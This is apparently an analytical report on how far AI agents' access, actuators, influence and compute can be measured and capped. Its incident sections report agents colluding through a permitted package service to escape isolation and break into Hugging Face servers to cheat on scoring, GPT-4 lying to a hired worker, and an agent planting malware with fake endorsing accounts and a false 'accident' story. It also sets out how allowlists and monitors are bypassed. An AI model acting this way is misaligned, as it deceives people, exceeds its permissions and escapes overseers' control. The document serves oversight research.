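The effect also depends on what the receiver already has. If two people agree that "one" stands for "Yes" and "zero" for the text of the King James Bible, a single bit can select either. Rinberg and colleagues tested a modern version in which a small language model asked a larger one ten yes/no questions about a problem, so only ten bits of answers had to pass between them. On easier benchmarks, the small model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that previously only stronger models had solved. Much of the gain came from the questioning itself, since the small model did nearly as well on most of these benchmarks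 when it answered its own questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a receiver can do a lot with almost no data than that ten bits can carry much expertise.

### Permitted destinations

Because the volume of data an agent sends is a poor guide to its effects, overseers usually also restrict where its messages can go. An allowlist lists the computers an agent may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest. An agent that can reach only a weather service cannot trade shares, no matter how fast its connection is.

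An allowlist makes network access detectable and excludable, but not usefully quantifiable. An overseer can count the destinations on the list, but the count is a poor measure of access because one bank can matter more than ten weather services. A single website's entry may also permit very different actions, such as reading a page and publishing one.

The list can also be misleading because the computers on it may pass on the agent's requests. Suppose an agent may contact only computer A, but A may contact B, and B may contact anything. If A and B forward requests, the agent can reach the whole internet through a list with one entry. To know what the agent can reach, the overseer has to follow every chain of connections and correctly judge what each computer will forward. An agent that finds an unknown flaw in one of those computers can add a link that the overseer doesn't know about.

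Monitoring connections inside a data centre is even harder. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing between AI chips so that an inspector can compare it with the work the operator declared. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips. Counting the data would be simple, but researchers do not yet know how to use it to verify that a cluster ran only the declared work.

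### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents have to exploit weaknesses in software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

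The agents used that service to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

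OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless. The agents already had the data they needed to submit, but thought the scoring system would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

On 9 July, the outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, as designed. The agent then got out through the package service, which OpenAI had permitted because some work needed it, and which had a flaw nobody knew about. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

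A cap on volume would have done little to stop the agents from coordinating, because they needed very little bandwidth to do it. The requests that METR quotes are around 250 characters long. If all 70,000 items had been that short, a 1-megabit-per-second connection could have carried them in under two and a half minutes, though some were files and must have been larger.

The message board also undermined any limit that applied to agents individually. OpenAI reports that the board let agents pool their work and computing power across tests that were supposed to be separate. An overseer who had capped each agent's compute would still have faced a group with the combined compute of hundreds of agents. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

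OpenAI did not detect the July activity until the 19th, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, although there had been warnings. An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May, and also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI rebuilt the package service after it failed on 4 July, and agents had a new message board running within a day of the tests restarting.

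OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions, but OpenAI assessed the monitor after it knew what to look for.

The account of how the isolation failed also comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope of their review did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the security damage extended. The two accounts agree on the main point about exclusion, which is that a service the agents were allowed to use became a channel they were not supposed to have.

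The incident is strong evidence against relying on a software barrier with a shared service behind it, but no evidence that agents can cross a gap where there is no connection. In its first response, OpenAI moved towards such a gap by denying all outbound network access from the research environment and removing the package service. This caps network access at zero, which also stops any legitimate work that needs the network.

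### Devices that act on the physical world

An AI agent on a network can use other people's machines even if it has no body of its own. These machines include actuators, which are devices that turn a signal into physical action, such as the motor in a robot arm or the valve in a chemical plant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists "AI has no body" among the objections to the idea that AI could eliminate humanity.

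An overseer can count devices of one kind, and each kind has units of its own:

| Actuator | A unit within its class | Who can refuse or stop its use |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Load it can lift, in kilograms | The factory or laboratory that runs it |
| Drone | Weight, range or flight time | The owner, or aviation authorities through the owner |
| DNA synthesiser | Letters of DNA produced | The company that runs it, or sometimes its manufacturer |
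| Hired person | Hours worked | The person, or the platform that arranges the job |

No single unit measures every kind of actuator, because there is no general way to rank them. A robot arm may lift a hundred times as much as a drone, but the drone can leave the building. A DNA synthesiser moves almost nothing, but what it makes may matter far more than any load.

Every device could be measured by its energy use or price, but neither measure would track what an overseer cares about. A DNA synthesiser may use less electricity than a welding robot. A $50,000 equipment cap would permit either dozens of small drones or one second-hand industrial arm, and it is hard to say why those should count as equal.

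Even within one class of actuator, the unit of measurement may not reflect danger. A gene for a fluorescent protein and a gene for a toxin can be the same length. Regulators have therefore dealt with actuators one class at a time, mostly by asking who is using a device and for what.

### Licence plates for drones

Drones are the clearest case of registration. American law requires owners to register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and lighter ones if they use them commercially. In October 2024 the register had about 790,000 entries. Hobbyists register once for all their drones, so the number of drones was higher.

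Since September 2023, registered drones have also had to broadcast a remote identification signal in flight, except at certain approved sites. Full enforcement began in March 2024. The signal gives the drone's identity, position, height and speed, and the location of its controller or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick it up, but only the authorities can match the identity to a name. The European Union has required a similar signal from most larger drones since January 2024.

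The remote identification signal makes drones easier to detect, but drones can fly without it. A missing signal can be a clue if police can see the drone on radar or camera. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that local police forces knew little about remote identification and had no convenient way to look up a drone's owner.

A manufacturer can use software to block a drone from flying in certain areas. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, did this for years, then replaced most of its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings in January 2025. Somebody who builds a drone from parts can leave out both the signal and the flight restrictions.

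The register lists a person or company, whatever software is flying the drone. That gives a court someone to hold responsible, but a cap on an agent's drones would also need a record of which ones the agent controls.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories order DNA by sending a company a file of letters, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Companies that screen orders first compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. This check depends on the sequence ordered, regardless of quantity.

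The supply of synthetic DNA is fairly concentrated. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that commits its members to screening, have claimed to hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. A determined customer can try suppliers outside the consortium, and benchtop machines let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA itself, so a complete screening system would need checks in the machines too.

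Screening catches less than it should. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that when they tested it, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The second result is more encouraging because suppliers could improve the screening once they knew about the flaw.

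Legal requirements to screen synthetic DNA orders lag behind the screening technology. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, starting in April 2025, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, but none had appeared by the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its draft Biotech Act.

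Drone identification and DNA screening work, to the extent that they do, because regulators can specify exactly which device or product each one covers. Neither measure helps with the other's problem, and a new kind of actuator would need its own rules.

### People as actuators

An agent that cannot get a drone can pay someone to fly one. Amazon's Mechanical Turk has let software assign tasks to people since 2005. Workers do those tasks on a screen, but TaskRabbit and similar services send people to assemble furniture or deliver a parcel.

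In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4, with some help from researchers, asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is designed for agents, which can use its programming interface to search for people and book them for physical tasks. The site's existence is weak evidence of how many jobs agents commission, but it shows that an agent no longer needs a person to do the hiring.

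People are the most general actuators available. A person can operate a robot arm or fly a drone, and a licensed pilot who takes a job from an agent passes every licensing check. A rule that keeps agents from controlling drones therefore has little effect unless it also covers agents' customers and contractors.

Hours of work can be added up, and platforms record them, but they are a poor measure of the abilities an agent gains by hiring people. At $25 an hour, a weekly spending limit of $150 would buy six hours, but an hour of a courier's time gives an agent very different abilities from an hour of a laboratory technician's. Headcounts are a poor measure of research talent for the same reason.

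Unlike a motor, a hired person can refuse a job or report it. This is a safeguard when the job is obviously wrong. The safeguard is weaker when the worker sees only a small part of the job, as when a courier carries a sealed box from one address to another. Workers may also not know that the customer is an agent.

Platforms could help by requiring agents to identify themselves and name a responsible owner, and by recording every job each owner's agents commission. That would allow a cap on hours or on types of job. As with cloud companies, each platform would see only its own share of an owner's jobs unless the law required platforms to pool their records.

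The agent's developer can more simply block hiring sites and payments to them. This stops working once the agent can send ordinary messages, since anyone with an email address is a potential helper. During the July incident, one agent suggested sending a single polite email asking a dataset's owner for access, but another agent rejected the idea.

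## Influence

An agent's influence is the difference it makes to what others do or believe. The polite email that one of the July agents suggested would have taken almost no effort to send, but its success would have depended on the dataset's owner. Influence is the hardest of the seven resources to meter, although lawmakers have found several things to count instead.

### A comparison with what would have happened anyway

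Someone who stands on a street corner and orders drivers to keep to the right will see them all comply, but they would have done so anyway. A police officer who sends the same drivers left, at a junction where most go straight on, has changed what they do. In 1957 the political scientist Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, used these two cases to define power, a word he used interchangeably with influence. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

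M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not act. Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays. If the professor politely recommends it and the chance stays at 1 per cent, the recommendation has an M of zero. If the professor threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 per cent, the threat has an M of 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably sends his son off swimming.

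A meter on a chip or a bank account records what happened. To measure an agent's influence, an overseer also needs to know what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that directly, because on any one occasion the agent either acts or does not.

Dahl distinguished an actor's power from its base, which is everything the actor can draw on to affect others. A president's base includes the veto, the right to appoint people to jobs, and personal charm. An overseer can inspect parts of a base but needs separate evidence of how others will respond to it.

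### Why influence does not add up

Values of M cannot be added as lengths and weights can, although M looks like a unit because it always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a manager has a 10 per cent chance of approving a request, and either of two colleagues could raise that to 90 per cent by asking. Each colleague has an M of 0.8, but their joint influence is at most 0.9, not 1.6, because the chance of approval cannot exceed 100 per cent. Another manager might approve only if both colleagues ask, in which case neither has any influence alone but together they have a great deal.

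Influence over different matters has no common scale either. Dahl could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought it would be arbitrary to say whether he or the police had more power. There is no valid way to combine the type of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one number. An overseer could invent weights, as Epoch AI does for chips, but would have to decide, for example, how many undergraduates' opinions count as much as one senator's.

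Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for tax and economic policy. Of the 12 senators in the top group on tax, three were also in the top group on foreign policy and six were in the bottom group. Any single score for a senator would therefore depend on how many votes of each kind went into it.

Theorists also disagree about what to measure. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's definition with one by James March, who defines influence as the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. Suppose one lobbyist raises a bill's chance of passing from 50 to 100 per cent, and another raises a different bill's chance from 10 to 90 per cent. The second has the larger M, Dahl's measure, at 0.8 against 0.5, but only the first has restricted the range of outcomes, because that bill can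 no longer fail.

### Three shareholders with 49, 49 and 2 votes

Voting should be the easiest place to measure influence, because written rules determine how votes turn into decisions. Consider a company with 100 votes, of which two shareholders hold 49 each and a third holds 2. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is the share of all combinations of the others' votes in which a given voter decides the result. For the holder of 2 votes, it works out like this:

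| First holder of 49 | Second holder of 49 | If the holder of 2 votes yes | If the holder of 2 votes no | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes | No |
| Yes | No | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| No | Yes | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| No | No | Fails | Fails | No |

The small shareholder is decisive in two cases out of four, so its power is ½. Each large shareholder also has a power of ½, since any two of the three can pass a proposal and nobody can pass one alone.

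Large changes in holdings may not affect this result. If each large shareholder gave the small one 10 votes, the holdings would be 39, 39 and 22, and everyone's power would still be ½. But if one large shareholder instead sold 2 votes to the other, the buyer would have 51 votes and all the power. Capping shares would therefore be a poor way to limit influence.

Banzhaf power does not always add up, either. Any two of the shareholders acting together have a power of 1, which is the sum of their separate powers. All three acting together also have a power of 1, although their separate powers sum to 1½.

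The figure of ½ also assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely. The small shareholder never decides the outcome if the two large shareholders always agree, and always decides it if they always disagree. The same 2 votes could therefore have a power of 0, ½ or 1 without any difference in the company's share register.

The rules alone can leave a holding with no influence. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) describes the voting system of the European Economic Community in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A resolution needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other countries cast exactly 11 yes votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

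### Finding influence before anyone uses it

Influence is harder to detect than an undeclared chip, which has a location and uses power. Influence lies in other people's dispositions, which mostly become visible only when people act on them. Until an agent makes a request, a thousand people who would comply look the same as a thousand who would refuse.

Even a full record of what people did can be misleading. Dahl and his colleagues treated a senator as influential if bills tended to pass when the senator voted for them and fail when the senator voted against them. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon", who guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way, would score very highly while influencing nobody. A senator who always copied the most powerful member would rank as high as that member. Watching what senators did before each vote would solve the problem, but Dahl doubted that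 anyone could collect many such observations, even for a body as visible as the US Senate.

An AI adviser is a chameleon too if it recommends only what a manager already intends to do. The log will then show the manager following all its advice, though its M is zero. The log can also miss real influence, because a manager who expects the adviser to object may quietly drop a plan, leaving no recommendation to log. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people often use power in a similar way, by keeping an issue from coming to a vote.

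An overseer that controls who hears from the agent can measure its influence better by running an experiment. Suppose a shop randomly shows an agent's recommendation to 5,000 of its 10,000 customers. If 6 per cent of them buy the product, against 5 per cent of the rest, the recommendation has an average M of about 0.01. Advertisers routinely run tests like this. The tests work for small decisions that many people make, and each measures influence only on the decision tested. They could not measure how much an agent had influenced a minister's decision on whether to sign a treaty.

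### Taking influence away

An overseer can take away influence that comes with a job, but not influence that comes from charm or trust. A president loses the veto and the power to make appointments on leaving office, and a company can withdraw an agent's authority to approve invoices. But if employees have learned to rely on the agent's judgement, they may keep following its old advice after the company switches it off.

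An agent also depends on other people for influence, which it gains whenever someone decides to believe it. When an agent needs a seller to get chips, the overseer can pressure the seller, but a person who believes the agent may have no obligation to the overseer. To prevent the agent from gaining influence, the overseer would have to convince people not to trust it or stop them from hearing what it produces, which would also remove most of its usefulness.

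People may also resist an attempt to take an AI system away. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when it launched a successor, and many users protested that they missed it. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned this, but its users' attachment to it helped to reverse its withdrawal. A regulator who confiscates chips doesn't have to worry about this kind of attachment.

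### Fake accounts in a UK government test

In July 2026, an AI agent used little more than some free accounts to try to influence a stranger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a challenge in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, which involved seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

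In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press for approval. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agent posted endorsements from accounts it controlled. When a user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, said the malicious part was an accident, and timed further endorsements to look like independent feedback.

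The maintainer refused to approve the code, so by that measure the agent had no influence, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the agent did influence other agents. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts.

Neither attempt needed much money or bandwidth. Fake accounts may be persuasive because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence, so an agent that controls five accounts can look like five people who have each checked the code. A spending limit would hardly affect this, but a limit on the number of accounts could help more if the overseer could tell which accounts belonged to the agent.

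AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This monitoring might have missed an agent that sent its messages openly. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the people it had contacted.

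The incident is good evidence that an agent may try to gain influence this way, but weak evidence of how often agents would do so elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world, but the maintainer faced the same pressure whatever the agent believed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in later simulations, the model frequently concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

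### Counting users and shares

Influence is hard to meter, but laws regularly set thresholds on things that tend to go with it. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as an average of at least 45 million active users a month in the EU over the previous six months. That is about 10 per cent of the EU's population. Like the compute thresholds in AI laws, this threshold triggers duties and does not impose a cap.

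The German fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, challenged its designation. It argued that only people exposed to the other sellers' information should count as users. Based on those sellers' share of its sales, it estimated that number at about 30 million, which is below the threshold. The European Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Zalando's chief executive complained that the Commission had counted his company's "visitors" but other companies' "users".

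In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Zalando's challenge to its designation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). According to Euronews (2025), the court reasoned that Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat them all as exposed. The law firm A&L Goodbody explains that visitors did not have to buy anything to be counted. Zalando has appealed. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including that the court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof.

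The Commission could have prevented some of this argument by setting a counting method through secondary legislation, as the Act allows. Euronews (2025) reported in March that it had not done so, so companies' figures could differ. A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. Garot notes in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* that the Act uses platforms' user numbers for three purposes: mandatory publication, designation and fees. Garot argues that the judgments should oblige the Commission to adopt one method for all three.

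These disputes resemble those about which operations count towards a training run. Courts and technical rules can settle them, so an overseer can meter a platform's users. But the number of people exposed to something is a poor measure of how much it changes them. A visitor who glances at a pair of shoes counts the same as one who changes their vote after reading a post. An AI adviser used by every member of the European Parliament would have 720 users, far below the threshold.

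Company law uses shares in a similar way. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose the stake within five business days. Investors who plan to influence how the company is run must also describe their plans. Investors who agree to act together count as one holder, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a stake. The EU threshold is also 5 per cent, but member states may set lower ones.

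These rules give other shareholders useful warning of a possible takeover. They work because shares have a clear unit and companies keep registers of them. But if the company with three shareholders were listed in the United States, both holders of 49 votes would have to disclose their stakes, while the holder of 2 votes would not, even though all three have the same Banzhaf power.

### A court that required the measurement of power

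The best evidence that influence can be metered comes from county government in New York State. Some counties have a board with one member per town and give members from larger towns more votes. In 1967 the state's highest court ruled that each member's power to affect the passage of legislation, not just their number of votes, must be roughly proportional to the population they represent. De Raaij and colleagues report that these counties have used computer analyses to set their voting weights ever since.

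Matching Banzhaf power to population can give strange results. One of the researchers calculated weights for Ontario County, whose board has 21 members. For decisions that need a three-quarters majority, the best match gave the town of Victor 26.5 per cent of the votes, although it has only 14.1 per cent of the people. With more than a quarter of the votes, Victor could block such decisions alone, even though its share of power by the Banzhaf measure was almost exactly its share of the population.

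This happens because the measure treats each member's vote as a coin flip. A three-quarters majority is then rare, and so are votes in which one member decides whether it is reached. De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming instead that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the majority required, here 75 per cent. That gives more proportional weights in their tests, but it is still an assumption about how people will vote.

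The coin-flip assumption implies that the chance of one vote deciding an election is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) examined American and European elections and found that the chance is roughly proportional to 1/n. Moving from 10,000 voters to a million therefore makes a decisive vote about 100 times less likely, rather than the 10 times the assumption implies. An overseer who relied on the standard index would overestimate the power of voters in large districts.

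### What a formula needs to know

Calculating a voting-power index requires the voting rules and a probability for every combination of the other voters' choices. Two other formal measures apply more widely but require more information. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed "empowerment" in 2005, defining it as the channel capacity, in bits, between an agent's actions and what it later senses. Calculating it requires a probability for every later observation given every possible sequence of actions. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define power as the average reward an agent could achieve across many possible goals, which requires a model of how every action changes the world, a probability for each goal, and a rule for how heavily to weight later rewards.

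Researchers can supply all of this for a simulated maze. For an agent that sends email, they would have to predict how each recipient would respond to every message the agent might send, and what the recipient would do if no message came.

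## When a cap on metered resources limits what an agent can do

An overseer that cannot meter an agent's influence can still cap the agent's compute, energy and spending. These caps limit the agent less if it can make up for the shortage with unmetered resources. An agent with too little compute to work out an answer might look it up, or persuade an expert to supply it. If that is easy, the cap will reduce the agent's use of compute but do little to limit what it can achieve.

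### Substitutes, complements and ceilings

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one is

Y = [aM^ρ + (1 − a)U^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is the agent's output, M is the amount of the metered resource and U is the amount of the unmetered one. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much M matters compared with U. The exponent ρ (the Greek letter rho) is at most 1 and sets how easily one resource replaces the other.

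If ρ is 1, the resources are perfect substitutes and the formula is a weighted sum. If ρ is very negative, output is close to the smaller of the two amounts, as with left and right shoes. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes M^a × U^(1 − a). Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The resources are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

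Suppose ρ is below 0 and the overseer caps M. As U grows, U^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a large number raised to a negative power is tiny. Only the first term is left, so output never exceeds

a^(1/ρ) × M

however large U becomes. If ρ is 0 or more, output keeps growing with U and has no ceiling. With a = 0.5 and M capped at 100, output is as follows:

| Unmetered resource (U) | Output at ρ = −1 | Output at ρ = 0 | Output at ρ = 0.5 |
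|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| Ceiling | 200 | None | None |

A hundredfold increase in U does not quite double output at ρ = −1, but multiplies it by 30 at ρ = 0.5. A stricter cap would not help much when ρ = 0.5. If U is 10,000, halving M to 50 cuts output from 198 to about 100 at ρ = −1, but only from 3,025 to 2,866 at ρ = 0.5, where even a complete ban on M would leave an output of 2,500.

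A ceiling may also be too high to matter. At ρ = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the ceiling is twice M. At an elasticity of 0.9, the resources are still complements, but the ceiling is 512 times M.

Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI with no compute cannot run at all. This shows that a complete ban would work, but not that a cap would, because at ρ = 0 output is zero without M, yet any positive amount of M allows unlimited output as long as U can keep growing.

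The formula simplifies by treating ρ as constant and output as a single number, whereas a real agent does many tasks. A cap on compute could severely limit an agent's ability to train a new model, which takes a lot of compute, without limiting its ability to persuade a stranger to approve malicious code, which takes little.

### Can research labour replace compute?

The best available estimates of how well other inputs can replace a capped resource concern AI research. Researchers use compute to test ideas, and good researchers may need fewer tests. If a treaty capped compute, companies could try to compensate by hiring more researchers or using AI systems that do research.

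*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

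The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling. The second model counted how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could afford. Those runs kept growing, so the price of each experiment rose faster than wages even though compute became cheaper. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. The two models therefore support opposite conclusions about a cap, although both use the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

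The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption would be harmless if the true ratio were different but constant. If the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong, especially the second, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

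Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10 per cent of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. They suggest randomly varying the labour and compute given to research teams, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

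Later work has not settled which model is right. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed and think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

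Some researchers have instead borrowed an elasticity from economic models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If both inputs had equal weight, the ceiling would be about three times M at 0.61 and about 30 times M at 0.83. Researchers who agree that labour and compute are complements could therefore still disagree by a factor of ten about how high a ceiling the cap sets.

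*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides more direct evidence that good judgement saves compute in small experiments. AI models and human experts designed experiments for eight research tasks, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. Since December 2025, the leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months.

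These tasks gave quick feedback and ran on a single chip, so they cannot show whether judgement would replace experiments on 10,000 chips. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, also improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

The effect of a cap also depends on which compute it covers. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty limits the size of each training run. If the largest legal run stopped growing, the compute needed for a near-frontier experiment would stop growing too. A company that doubled its research compute could then run twice as many of these experiments. A limit on run size alone would therefore ease the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model. To maintain the bottleneck, the overseer would also have to cap the total compute that companies use for research.

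### How better algorithms loosen a cap

So far M has stood for a fixed amount of useful computing, but better algorithms and data let the same chips do more. If A is the efficiency of the software, with A = 1 when the cap begins, the agent's effective compute is A × M and the ceiling becomes

a^(1/ρ) × A × M

If A triples every year, the ceiling of 200 in the example rises to 5,400 after three years. With U still at 10,000, output at ρ = −1 rises from 198 to about 4,250, although the agent complies with the cap throughout.

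Estimates of how fast A grows vary widely. The lowest commonly cited figure, 3 times a year, comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and colleagues. The highest, 60 times, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several levels of ability. The 60 figure is an average that depends on subjective weights for the levels, and the median of the same data is 16. MIRI forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

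Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. It warns that estimates like MIRI's depend on very few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 244 million in a year.

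The choice between 3, 10 and 60 matters enormously for a cap of 10^25 operations per training run:

| Efficiency gain per year | What the cap allows after three years, in operations at the original efficiency | Operations then needed to match an original 10^25 run | Time that would take on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^22 | 18 days |
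| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 2 hours |

The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak rate, and uses Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 unmonitored chips. After three years, a cluster of that size would be too slow for most purposes at 3 times a year, but at 10 times a year it could match a run that once needed 10,000 chips for about a month.

An overseer could lower the cap each year, but would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Tracking new chips should work for longer because it does not depend on cluster size. Barnett argues that governments would probably also have to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work, but this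 would be much less effective if AI systems did the research.

These estimates mostly describe how quickly developers catch up with an existing ability. The best models have depended much more on scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier. Yet the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. A cap should therefore be much better at limiting the leading models than at preventing developers from reaching a particular ability.

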